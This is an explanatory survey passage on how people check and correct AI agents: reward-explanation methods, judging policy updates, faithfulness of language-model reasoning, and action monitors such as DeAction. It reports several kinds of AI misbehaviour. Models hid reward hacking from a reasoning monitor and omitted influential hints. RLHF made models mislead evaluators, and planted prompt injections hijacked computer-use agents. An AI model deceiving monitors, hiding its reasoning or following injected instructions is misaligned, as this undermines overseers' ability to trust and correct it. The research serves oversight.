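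The user might conclude that the reward penalises swerving, or that it penalises being close to the other lane. Both guesses fit, so she now faces the kind of ambiguity that the car faced with the pedestrian and the dogs. A second pair, in which the car swerves away from the other lane, could separate them. This makes the choice of pairs important, and the researchers have software search for pairs that do well on six criteria:

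- The two trajectories receive very different rewards.
- They are otherwise similar.
- They differ from the pairs that the user has already seen.
- They start in a state where the agent strongly favours some actions over others.
- The alternative is something that an agent trained on this reward might do.
- Both are short.

The software scores each pair by a weighted sum of these criteria. One version searches many possible sequences of actions and takes about 15 seconds per pair. Another makes the agent depart from its original route a few times, then lets its policy continue, and takes about 5 seconds.

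To test the explanations, the researchers used a grid that represents a burning building, where an agent rescues people and uses a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by a trained agent. They then gave 800 pairs of trajectories to a neural network that stood in for a human user, and used it to predict the average reward of new trajectories. The slower search produced the most informative pairs, and random pairs were much less informative. Even with the best pairs, the correlation between the predictions and the real values was no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. This was partly because the reward often gave different values to situations that looked much the same.

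A person would not look through 800 pairs, and would learn from them differently. Choosing pairs with a large difference in reward helped the network most, while preferring short trajectories hardly helped. People can keep track of only a few differences at once, so short trajectories may help them more. The test also measured only whether the network could predict the learned reward, not whether a person could spot where it was wrong.

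### Scoring a reward against the user's ranking

A user may not be able to interpret a reward at all but still know which of two deliveries she prefers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such preferences into a score for a reward, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the software ranks them by their return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

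$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only according to the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only according to the person. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

While the child is asleep, the parcel robot could take the long route, leave the parcel at the door, or take the short route past her. These are listed from the user's most to least preferred. The table shows the coefficient for learned rewards that differ only in the penalty for passing the child.

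| Penalty | Returns under the learned reward | P | Q | X₀ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short 4, long 2, leave 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 3 | Long 2, short 1, leave 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Long 2, short 0, leave 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | Long 2, leave 0, short −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a penalty of 3, the robot would take the long route whenever it knew that the child was asleep, as its user wants. The coefficient would still be only 0.33, because the robot would go past the child rather than leave the parcel if someone locked a door on the long route. Comparing whole rankings can therefore expose a flaw that has not yet affected the robot's behaviour.

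The coefficient depends on the order of the returns but not on their size. A penalty of 50 would also give a coefficient of 1, although it would be far too high for a robot that can't tell whether the child is there. If she naps there one afternoon in five, the short route's expected return under the learned reward would be 4 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 instead of 3, so the robot would always go the long way.

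To catch errors like this, the user can rank gambles as well as single trajectories. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so this gamble ranks above staying parked under the reward. Most people would presumably rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

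The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. The participants repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food and water in which the agent can eat only if it isn't thirsty. They were given a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and asked to pick the reward that matched it better. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward did better than agents trained on the other.

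| Information in addition to the two rewards | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| The coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The two improvements in accuracy and the reductions in workload were significant. More than half of the participants did no better than chance when they had only the rewards, so even specialists find it hard to predict behaviour by reading a reward. Most participants liked the version with the plot best. One said it showed which trajectories the reward ranked differently from the expert, which is also what someone would need to know to correct the reward.

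However, the ranking was better than most users could provide. The researchers generated it from the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, and they used the same measure to decide which reward was better. A real user would make mistakes and contradict herself, so a low score might result from her errors rather than a flawed reward. She would also need to rank a varied set of trajectories. Twelve gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in this small grid, but a household robot can do many more kinds of things.

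### Features that nobody has named

REVEALE and the coffee robot both need somebody to list the features in advance. The tester can see that dogs have too little weight only if "dogs" is on the list, and the robot can't ask about a laptop that isn't on its list. Wehner and colleagues' explanations need only the reward's scores, so they work with any kind of reward. However, the network in their experiment did receive 46 handmade features. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs no features.

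A ranking can therefore suggest that the list of features is incomplete. Suppose the parcel robot's features are the length of the route and the time of delivery, and its user ranks two deliveries that match on both, but only one went past the sleeping child. Any reward based on those two features gives the deliveries the same return. The pair counts towards X₀ whatever the weights are, so the coefficient can't reach 1. If every choice of weights leaves the same pair tied, the user or a developer can stop adjusting the weights and compare the two recordings to see what else differs.

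## Checking whether a correction helped

Whether the user has patched the policy or corrected the reward, she ends up with a new policy and has to decide whether to keep it. If J_U is again the expected return under her own reward, she needs to know whether

$$J_U(\pi_{\text{new}})>J_U(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

The user can't calculate how much reward either policy earns, because she has never written her reward down. She can only watch both policies in a few situations and guess how they compare in the rest, so it matters which situations she sees.

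The user of the parcel robot described earlier corrected it while the child was napping. The robot may have learned to take the long route only when the child is asleep, which raises her average score from 3 to 3.6, or to take it every day, which lowers the average to 2. If she tests the robot during another nap, both policies look equally good. She would have to watch an afternoon without a nap to see that the second is worse than the original policy.

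### How a correction can go wrong

A robot can learn the wrong lesson because it has no way to represent the right one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot keeps track of its distance from the table but not from people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot concludes that this is what she wanted. The usual learning rule is

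$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where Φ(ξ_R) contains the features of the robot's planned path, Φ(ξ_H) those of the path after her push, and α is the learning rate. The weights θ are costs here. If the push reduces the total distance from the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the cost of distance from the table rises by 0.2. From then on, the robot moves lower but not necessarily any farther from her.

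The researchers' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way of getting the change that the robot noticed. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down. The robot estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where u_H is her push, u_H* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows, and k is the number of dimensions of a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If she pushed with a strength of 5 when 1 would have been enough, the estimate is 7/48, or about 0.15. If she pushed with a strength of 1.1, it is about 17. A low value suggests that she meant something else, so the robot should learn little from the push.

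In data from 12 people, the estimate was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting. The check prevents a bad update but leaves the policy mostly unchanged, and the user still has to find out that her correction did nothing.

Feedback can also mislead an agent because people judge actions relative to what they expect. In an experiment from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog after seeing it perform its task badly, adequately or well. They rated the same action positively or negatively depending on how well they thought the dog was doing. Praise may therefore only indicate improvement, and an algorithm that treats it as a sign of correct behaviour could settle for mediocre behaviour.

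Even a correction that the agent interprets properly can change its behavior in other states, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single training update, based on 32 stored steps, changed the preferred action of DQN agents playing Atari games in about 10% of states. They asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

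Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes evidently don't affect the score, and they are more common when the best two actions have similar values. But the score is based on the task reward, which may not depend on everything the user cares about. The tea robot's reward is the same whether it approaches its owner's chair from the front or from behind, so an update meant to change what it does in the kitchen could also change how it approaches her. Schaul and colleagues studied ordinary training, not users' corrections, so it is unclear how often corrections would have such side effects.

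### Do people assume that feedback helps?

Engineers may assume that a correction helped. According to *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), people who train language models on human feedback commonly take a rising learned reward as a sign that the model is improving, although nobody has proven this link. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites research in which users kept or increased their trust in a model after an update, whether or not it had improved.

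Other experiments found the opposite. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people the output of a system that supposedly detected faces in photographs. Participants who corrected its mistakes and believed it was learning from their corrections trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. This happened even when the system's accuracy improved.

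The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), the systems were right 80% of the time throughout. The 107 people who reviewed face detection, some of them from the earlier study, thought on average that the system got worse. In two experiments with 144 and 94 people, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the words that had influenced it most. Participants in these experiments thought the system got better, including those who gave it no feedback.

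The researchers suspect that a missed face is an obvious error, while people can come to accept a system's choice of important words. They did not test this directly, and they studied classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. If they are right, users whose corrections are a matter of taste may be especially likely to see improvement where there is none.

Feedback can also make an agent's mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports on language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of. In a programming task, this training raised evaluators' approval by 14.3% but barely made the programs more correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A robot that learns from its owner's approval might similarly learn to do better only when the owner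 is watching.

### Five rounds of corrections

*Assessing Policy Updates* is the most direct test of whether people can judge the result of their own corrections. An agent moved around a grid containing coloured balls, lava and a goal. It scored 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for every step. Participants saw these weights, so the "user's reward" was a rule they were given, not their own preference.

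The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights. Some avoided lava more strongly than others, for instance, or preferred different balls. After a tutorial and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds:

1. She watched the agent play on one board.
2. She went back over the game and, wherever she disagreed with an action, gave the one she preferred.
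3. The software looked at similar policies among the six and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections so far.
4. In most groups, she saw the old and new policies side by side on a board.
5. She kept the old policy or accepted the new one.

Step 3 shows how an update can do harm even if every correction is right. The software counts agreement only in states where she objected, so the new policy may match her corrections but lose behaviour she was happy with.

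The 280 participants were in four groups. One group of 69 got only a notice that the agent had been updated, and the software adopted each update automatically. Another 62 saw the agent's old and updated policies on the board they had just corrected, and 76 saw them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18. The remaining 73 saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers told everyone that an update could make the agent better or worse.

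People who saw the most contrasting board were significantly better than every other group at choosing the policy with the higher average score across all 18 boards. People who saw the corrected board were better than those who saw the most contrasting board at choosing the policy that did best on the corrected board. The difference was greatest for harmful updates.

| Type of update and what counted as correct | Saw the corrected board | Saw the most contrasting board |
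|---|---|---|
| Improvement, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful, judged across the 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw only the corrected board accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That may be part of the reason, but the study didn't measure this tendency separately, and the group that saw no demonstration didn't choose whether to accept updates.

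A simpler explanation is that an update can help on the corrected board without helping overall. In that group, the updates improved the agent on the corrected board 74% of the time, but across all boards only 65% of the time. At least 9 in every 100 updates therefore helped on the corrected board but not overall, about a quarter of the 35 that didn't help overall. Someone who accepted such an update after seeing the corrected board may have judged what she saw correctly.

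Better choices led to better agents. The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the group that saw the most contrasting boards, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 with no demonstration. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game for a bonus that depended on the score. Those who had seen contrasting boards chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant. The contrasting-board group was the only one in which people who handed over the game had better agents than people who didn't. This is better evidence of well-placed trust than the number who handed it over.

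Participants' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three boards. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the most contrasting one and 4.61 for a random one. When asked whether the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, participants rated the corrected board significantly higher than the other two. This is reasonable, since that board shows the effect of a correction most directly. But a designer who relied on this rating would choose the display that let through most of the harmful updates.

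### Finding a contrast without the scoring rule

The software found the most contrasting board by scoring both policies with the true reward. A real system doesn't have the user's reward, and if it did, it could work out which policy was better without asking the user. The study shows that people benefit from seeing this board, but not that a real system could find it. Random boards need no scoring rule, but they were significantly less helpful.

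A system could use the task reward or a learned reward instead, but that reward may contain the mistake the user is looking for. The system could then miss the sleeping child, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

Even with the true reward, a user who sees only one board can misjudge a correction. Suppose the parcel robot used to always take the short route and now always takes the long one. The new policy is better by 3 during a nap and worse by 2 on other afternoons. The software would show the nap because the contrast is larger, and the user would probably accept a policy that scores one point lower per afternoon on average.

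Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, find differences between two agents without knowing what the user wants. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the agents would choose different actions:

1. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulator. In every state, the software also asks the other agent what it would do.
2. When they disagree, the software lets each agent continue separately for a few steps and records both.
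3. It then returns to the leader's run and looks for the next disagreement.
4. After several runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which places they visit.
5. The user sees the most important disagreements as short videos, with both agents on the screen.

To rank the disagreements, the software compares the states in which the two agents end up, s_L and s_D:

$$\text{Im}=\lvert V(s_L)-V(s_D)\rvert$$

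Here V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good the state s is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the state the leader reaches at 0.9 and 0.8, and the state the other agent reaches at 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right but they end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

Finding disagreements requires no reward, but ranking them depends on the agents' values. The ranking sensibly leaves out differences that don't matter by those values, but, as with HIGHLIGHTS, they may matter to the user. If a correction changed the side from which the tea robot approaches the chair, the full list would include the disagreement, but the ranking would put it at the bottom.

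Amitai and Amir compared their disagreement videos with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent. In the first study, 74 people had to pick the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better for all three pairs of agents. Some people who saw separate summaries thought the best agent was "very indecisive", apparently because of one clip in which it jumped back and forth between logs.

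The Frogger agents differed in skill. A second study, with 45 people, is closer to the problem of misaligned behaviour because its agents drove on a highway with different rewards, such as for keeping their distance or for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which agent showed each trait more strongly. Showing disagreements worked significantly better than showing separate summaries for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because one agent's separate summary happened to show it in only one lane. It had no significant advantage for the other pair. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly in either study, even though people shown disagreements chose better in Frogger. Neither study compared an agent before and after a correction.

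A disagreement between the old and new policies may reflect either different priorities or a loss of competence. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to tell which. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents strongly favour their own action, value the starting state about equally, and rate their own outcomes about equally. If one agent rates its outcome much lower, the disagreement probably reflects a lack of ability. After a correction, this could help a developer decide whether to change the reward or train the agent for longer. But an agent with the wrong goal may still rate its outcome highly, so the user has to judge which agent's preferences are closer to her own.

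### What to show after a correction

*Assessing Policy Updates* suggests combining the corrected board with a contrasting one, though the study didn't test the combination. The corrected case shows whether the correction worked, and other cases show how widely it applies. For the parcel robot, the user could check four situations.

| Situation | What she wants | What it means if the robot does something else |
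|---|---|---|
| The child is asleep by the short route | The long route | The correction didn't work |
| The child is at school | The short route | The correction applies too widely |
| The child is asleep on the sofa by another route | A route that avoids her | The robot has learned to avoid a place, not a sleeping child |
| The child is asleep and someone has locked a door on the long route | The robot leaves the parcel | The robot still gives too little weight to the child |

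She could choose these cases because she knows what she meant by the correction. A search for disagreements could add cases she didn't think of, and the number of disagreements is also informative. In 100 simulated afternoons with 20 naps, a robot that had learned the right rule would take a different route from the old one 20 times, while one that had learned always to take the long route would differ 100 times. The user could tell that 100 is too many without a scoring rule.

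Comparing whole routes is probably more useful here than comparing single actions. If the new policy comes from retraining a neural network, churn could produce thousands of small disagreements that don't affect anything she cares about. The comparison requires a simulator and a copy of the old policy. Without a simulator, she can still try the robot on a few ordinary afternoons before relying on it. If she has the old copy, she can undo the correction if it makes things worse.

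## Language-model agents that explain themselves in words

An agent built on a language model can write its own explanation of what it did, whereas the owner of the stairs robot needs separate software to find out why it took the long way round. A language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser. Many agents in use in 2026 are of this kind, and their training includes reinforcement learning. They write plans before they start, reasons as they work and summaries when they finish.

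### Words and actions from one network

Software calculates reward bars from the same values that determine the agent's choice. Influence predictors are one step removed, but researchers can still check them against what the agent does, and in the small grid they matched its action about three-quarters of the time. A language model's explanation involves no such calculation. The network that picks the actions also picks the words. If s is everything the model has in front of it, it produces its output in the order

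$$c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,c),\qquad e\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,c,a)$$

where c is the reasoning it writes before acting (its chain of thought), a is the action and e is the explanation it writes afterwards. The reasoning can affect the action, because the model reads it before acting. But the action also depends directly on s, so something in s can decide the matter without appearing in the reasoning. The later explanation can't have affected the action at all, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

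Suppose an agent books the first hotel listed on a web page and writes that the hotel is central and has good reviews. Both statements may be true even if the agent would have booked whichever hotel came first. The user can't tell from the explanation, but she could find out by reordering the list and asking the agent to choose again.

Text has one great advantage over influence predictors because a model can mention anything it has words for, while influence predictors cover only the sources of reward that a designer has named. A language model controlling the parcel robot could write "the short route passes a child who is asleep" even if no one had thought of the child in advance.

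However, training does little to make an agent state what decided its answer. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the outcome, such as a correct answer, so two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one mentions what decided it. Rewarding explanations that people like would favour convincing ones, which may not be true. Penalising suspicious reasoning can also backfire. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model checked an agent's reasoning for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward. Under too much training pressure, agents learned to exploit the flaw without revealing it in their reasoning.

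### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often a model's reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their results and applies the same kind of test to 12 models, including one of the two that they had tested. It works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
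2. It answers the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the hint changes its answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it for 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

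That was the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* puts disclosure in the same experiments at well under 20% of cases, but on either account most of the explanations left out a cause that the researchers knew about. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a reliable sign of openness.

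Chen and colleagues also looked at what happened when reinforcement learning led models to use the hints more to earn reward. According to Young, the models' reasoning then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying result for detecting misaligned behaviour. A Pong agent that could write might similarly explain its moves by the position of the ball and leave out the opponent's paddle.

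The 12 open-weight models Young tested did better on the whole. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rates are not very precise. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. But that is much smaller than the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, so a low rate is evidently not inevitable.

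Which text the user reads also matters, because someone who reads only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and deliberately avoid mentioning it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

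Answering a multiple-choice question takes one decision, whereas an agent may make hundreds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often reveal reward hacking in their reasoning when the exploit takes several steps to work out, but often don't when it is more direct. Reading the reasoning may therefore be more useful for long tasks than the results with hints suggest. A user who reads that an agent is going to edit a test so that its program passes has found a problem, but she learns much less if the reasoning mentions nothing of the kind.

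This kind of evidence appears to be getting harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The overview reports no test of whether ordinary users could follow the model's reasoning.

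### Judging the action instead of the explanation

One way to avoid relying on an agent's account of itself is to check each action before it happens. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, developed a method for doing this with computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, and not of some other instruction, such as one that an attacker has planted on a web page.
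- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It can reasonably be seen as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action that fails any of these is misaligned, but an aligned action doesn't have to be the best one available. For example, an agent that opens two wrong menus while looking for a setting is inefficient, but its actions are aligned because it is genuinely trying to do the task.

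This is more lenient than comparing the agent's behaviour with the best alternative under the user's reward. The stairs robot's detour would count as aligned even if its owner would much rather have her tea hot. That makes sense for a check on single actions, since a system that stopped the agent at every unnecessary click would be unusable. But a series of defensible actions can still lead to something the user doesn't want, such as a hotel that fits her request but that she would never have chosen.

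To test detection methods, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 558 recorded runs containing 2,264 labelled actions. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed an attacker's instructions, 210 caused harm by mistake and 228 were irrelevant to the task. Harmful mistakes are rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers created more. A language model picked an unintended goal, such as deleting a certain file, an agent carried it out as a separate task, and the researchers inserted those actions into a normal run. Three people labelled each action, and their close agreement suggests that most cases were clear-cut. But a stranger would find it hard to label actions that go against a personal preference, such as one owner's dislike of robots behind her chair.

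A language model does the detecting, not the user. The researchers' system, DeAction, intercepts each action before the agent carries it out:

1. A quick check approves the action if it is clearly a normal step in the task.
2. Otherwise, the model examines the action more thoroughly. It looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's goal.
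3. If the action seems misaligned, DeAction tells the agent why, and the agent proposes another.
4. The new action goes through the same process, up to a limit of three corrections in the experiments.

DeAction takes as input the instruction, the screen, the proposed action and short summaries of the earlier steps. It doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so an unfaithful chain of thought can't mislead it. But a language model also generates DeAction's own reasons, which could be unfaithful in the same way.

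With the strongest model tested, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions in MisActBench, and 89.9% of its warnings were right. The better of two earlier methods caught 73.6%, but only 61.3% of its warnings were right. DeAction was best at detecting actions that followed planted instructions. It was less good at detecting the agent's own mistakes and irrelevant actions, which are closer to the problems of the stairs robot and the parcel robot.

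Warnings would probably be less reliable in everyday use, where misaligned actions should be rarer than the 44% in MisActBench. The reported rates imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If only one action in 100 were misaligned and these rates held, DeAction would raise about 0.8 correct warnings and 6.8 false ones per 100 actions, so about one warning in ten would be right. The true share could be higher, since everyday actions may be easier to approve.

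The researchers also ran DeAction with three working agents. Some tasks contained planted instructions and others were ordinary.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction's protection against attacks is impressive, and it reduced task completion only slightly. The checks took an average of 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. DeAction flagged 16% of the steps, and the agents corrected 78% of these. No users took part in these runs, so it remains unknown whether a person who read DeAction's reasons would have made better decisions.

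### Editing and approving a plan

People can also do the checking themselves, as early as the planning stage. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Three of the six tasks came with a flawed plan.

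Participants who got involved improved the results by fixing flawed plans and errors in execution. But their involvement did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues counted trust as accurate if the participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating, or distrusted one with a lower rating. They suspect that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Getting involved also demanded a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. The study measured the burden on participants as workload, not time. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but those might be harder to spot.

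*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that combines editable plans with requests for approval. Its agents can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user can rewrite the plan before the agents start and take over the browser at any time. The user must approve any action that can't be undone, such as uploading a file. When an action may or may not be reversible, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

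In a test with 162 questions, the system's success rate rose from 30.3% on its own to 51.9% with help from a simulated user, another language model that had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user also supplied an answer whenever the agents gave none. The test shows that good advice helps, but not that people would notice when to give it. Twelve people also tried the system. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and several liked this option. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether editing the plans improved the results.

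### Reading the log afterwards

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried Magentic-UI. One of their tasks was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. Another said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

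Some problems were closer to misaligned behaviour than to failure. For example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state, which raises the price, and only two participants noticed. A log of the agent's actions would not show this assumption, because the agent made it by leaving a box unticked.

In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed.

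| Summary | Judged a wrong answer correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants' reasons suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a sensible sequence of steps can easily include one that went wrong.

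For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
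| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the difference did not come from catching errors. The checklist seems to have made participants somewhat faster and, when they were wrong, more confident. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but the increase in confidence is the best evidence here that an explanation can raise unwarranted trust.

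The design of the checklist may have contributed. If the log wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which made the false claim look official. The study also had no group without a log, so it can't show whether logs help people catch errors. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which is a good check but removes the reason for using an agent.

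People may read even less when nobody is watching. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip an agent's reasoning or give up on it because it takes too much time or attention. A preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't realise their oversight has lapsed. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. Interviews can show what people do to stay in control, but they can't measure how many errors people catch.

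### Stopping and rewinding

Watching the agent live lets a user stop it before it does harm. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate their visitors. Supervision helped, mainly because participants were cautious and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching between the two. They often missed actions while reading.

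*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose agents work as a team by sending each other messages. It saves the agents' state before every message, so a developer can go back to any point, change a message and let the agents continue from there. If she suspects that an instruction was too vague, she can make it more specific and see what the agents do. She is testing a counterfactual by running the real agents, so the result doesn't depend on their explanations being faithful.

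Six people looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a simpler version that could not rewind the run. They described the errors equally well with both, though five of the six preferred AGDebugger. The logs were 71 and 90 messages long, and participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before their first edit. Unlike a typical user checking an agent's work, they knew from the start that the runs had failed and what the right answers were.

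Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, using a list of the errors the first group had found, and two succeeded. Participants said the edits helped them understand what the agents were doing, but Epperson and colleagues did not test this understanding separately. Steering is difficult partly because a language model may respond differently each time, even to the same message. A developer who gets a better result after changing an instruction should therefore repeat the run a few times, with and without the change, before concluding that the change caused the improvement.
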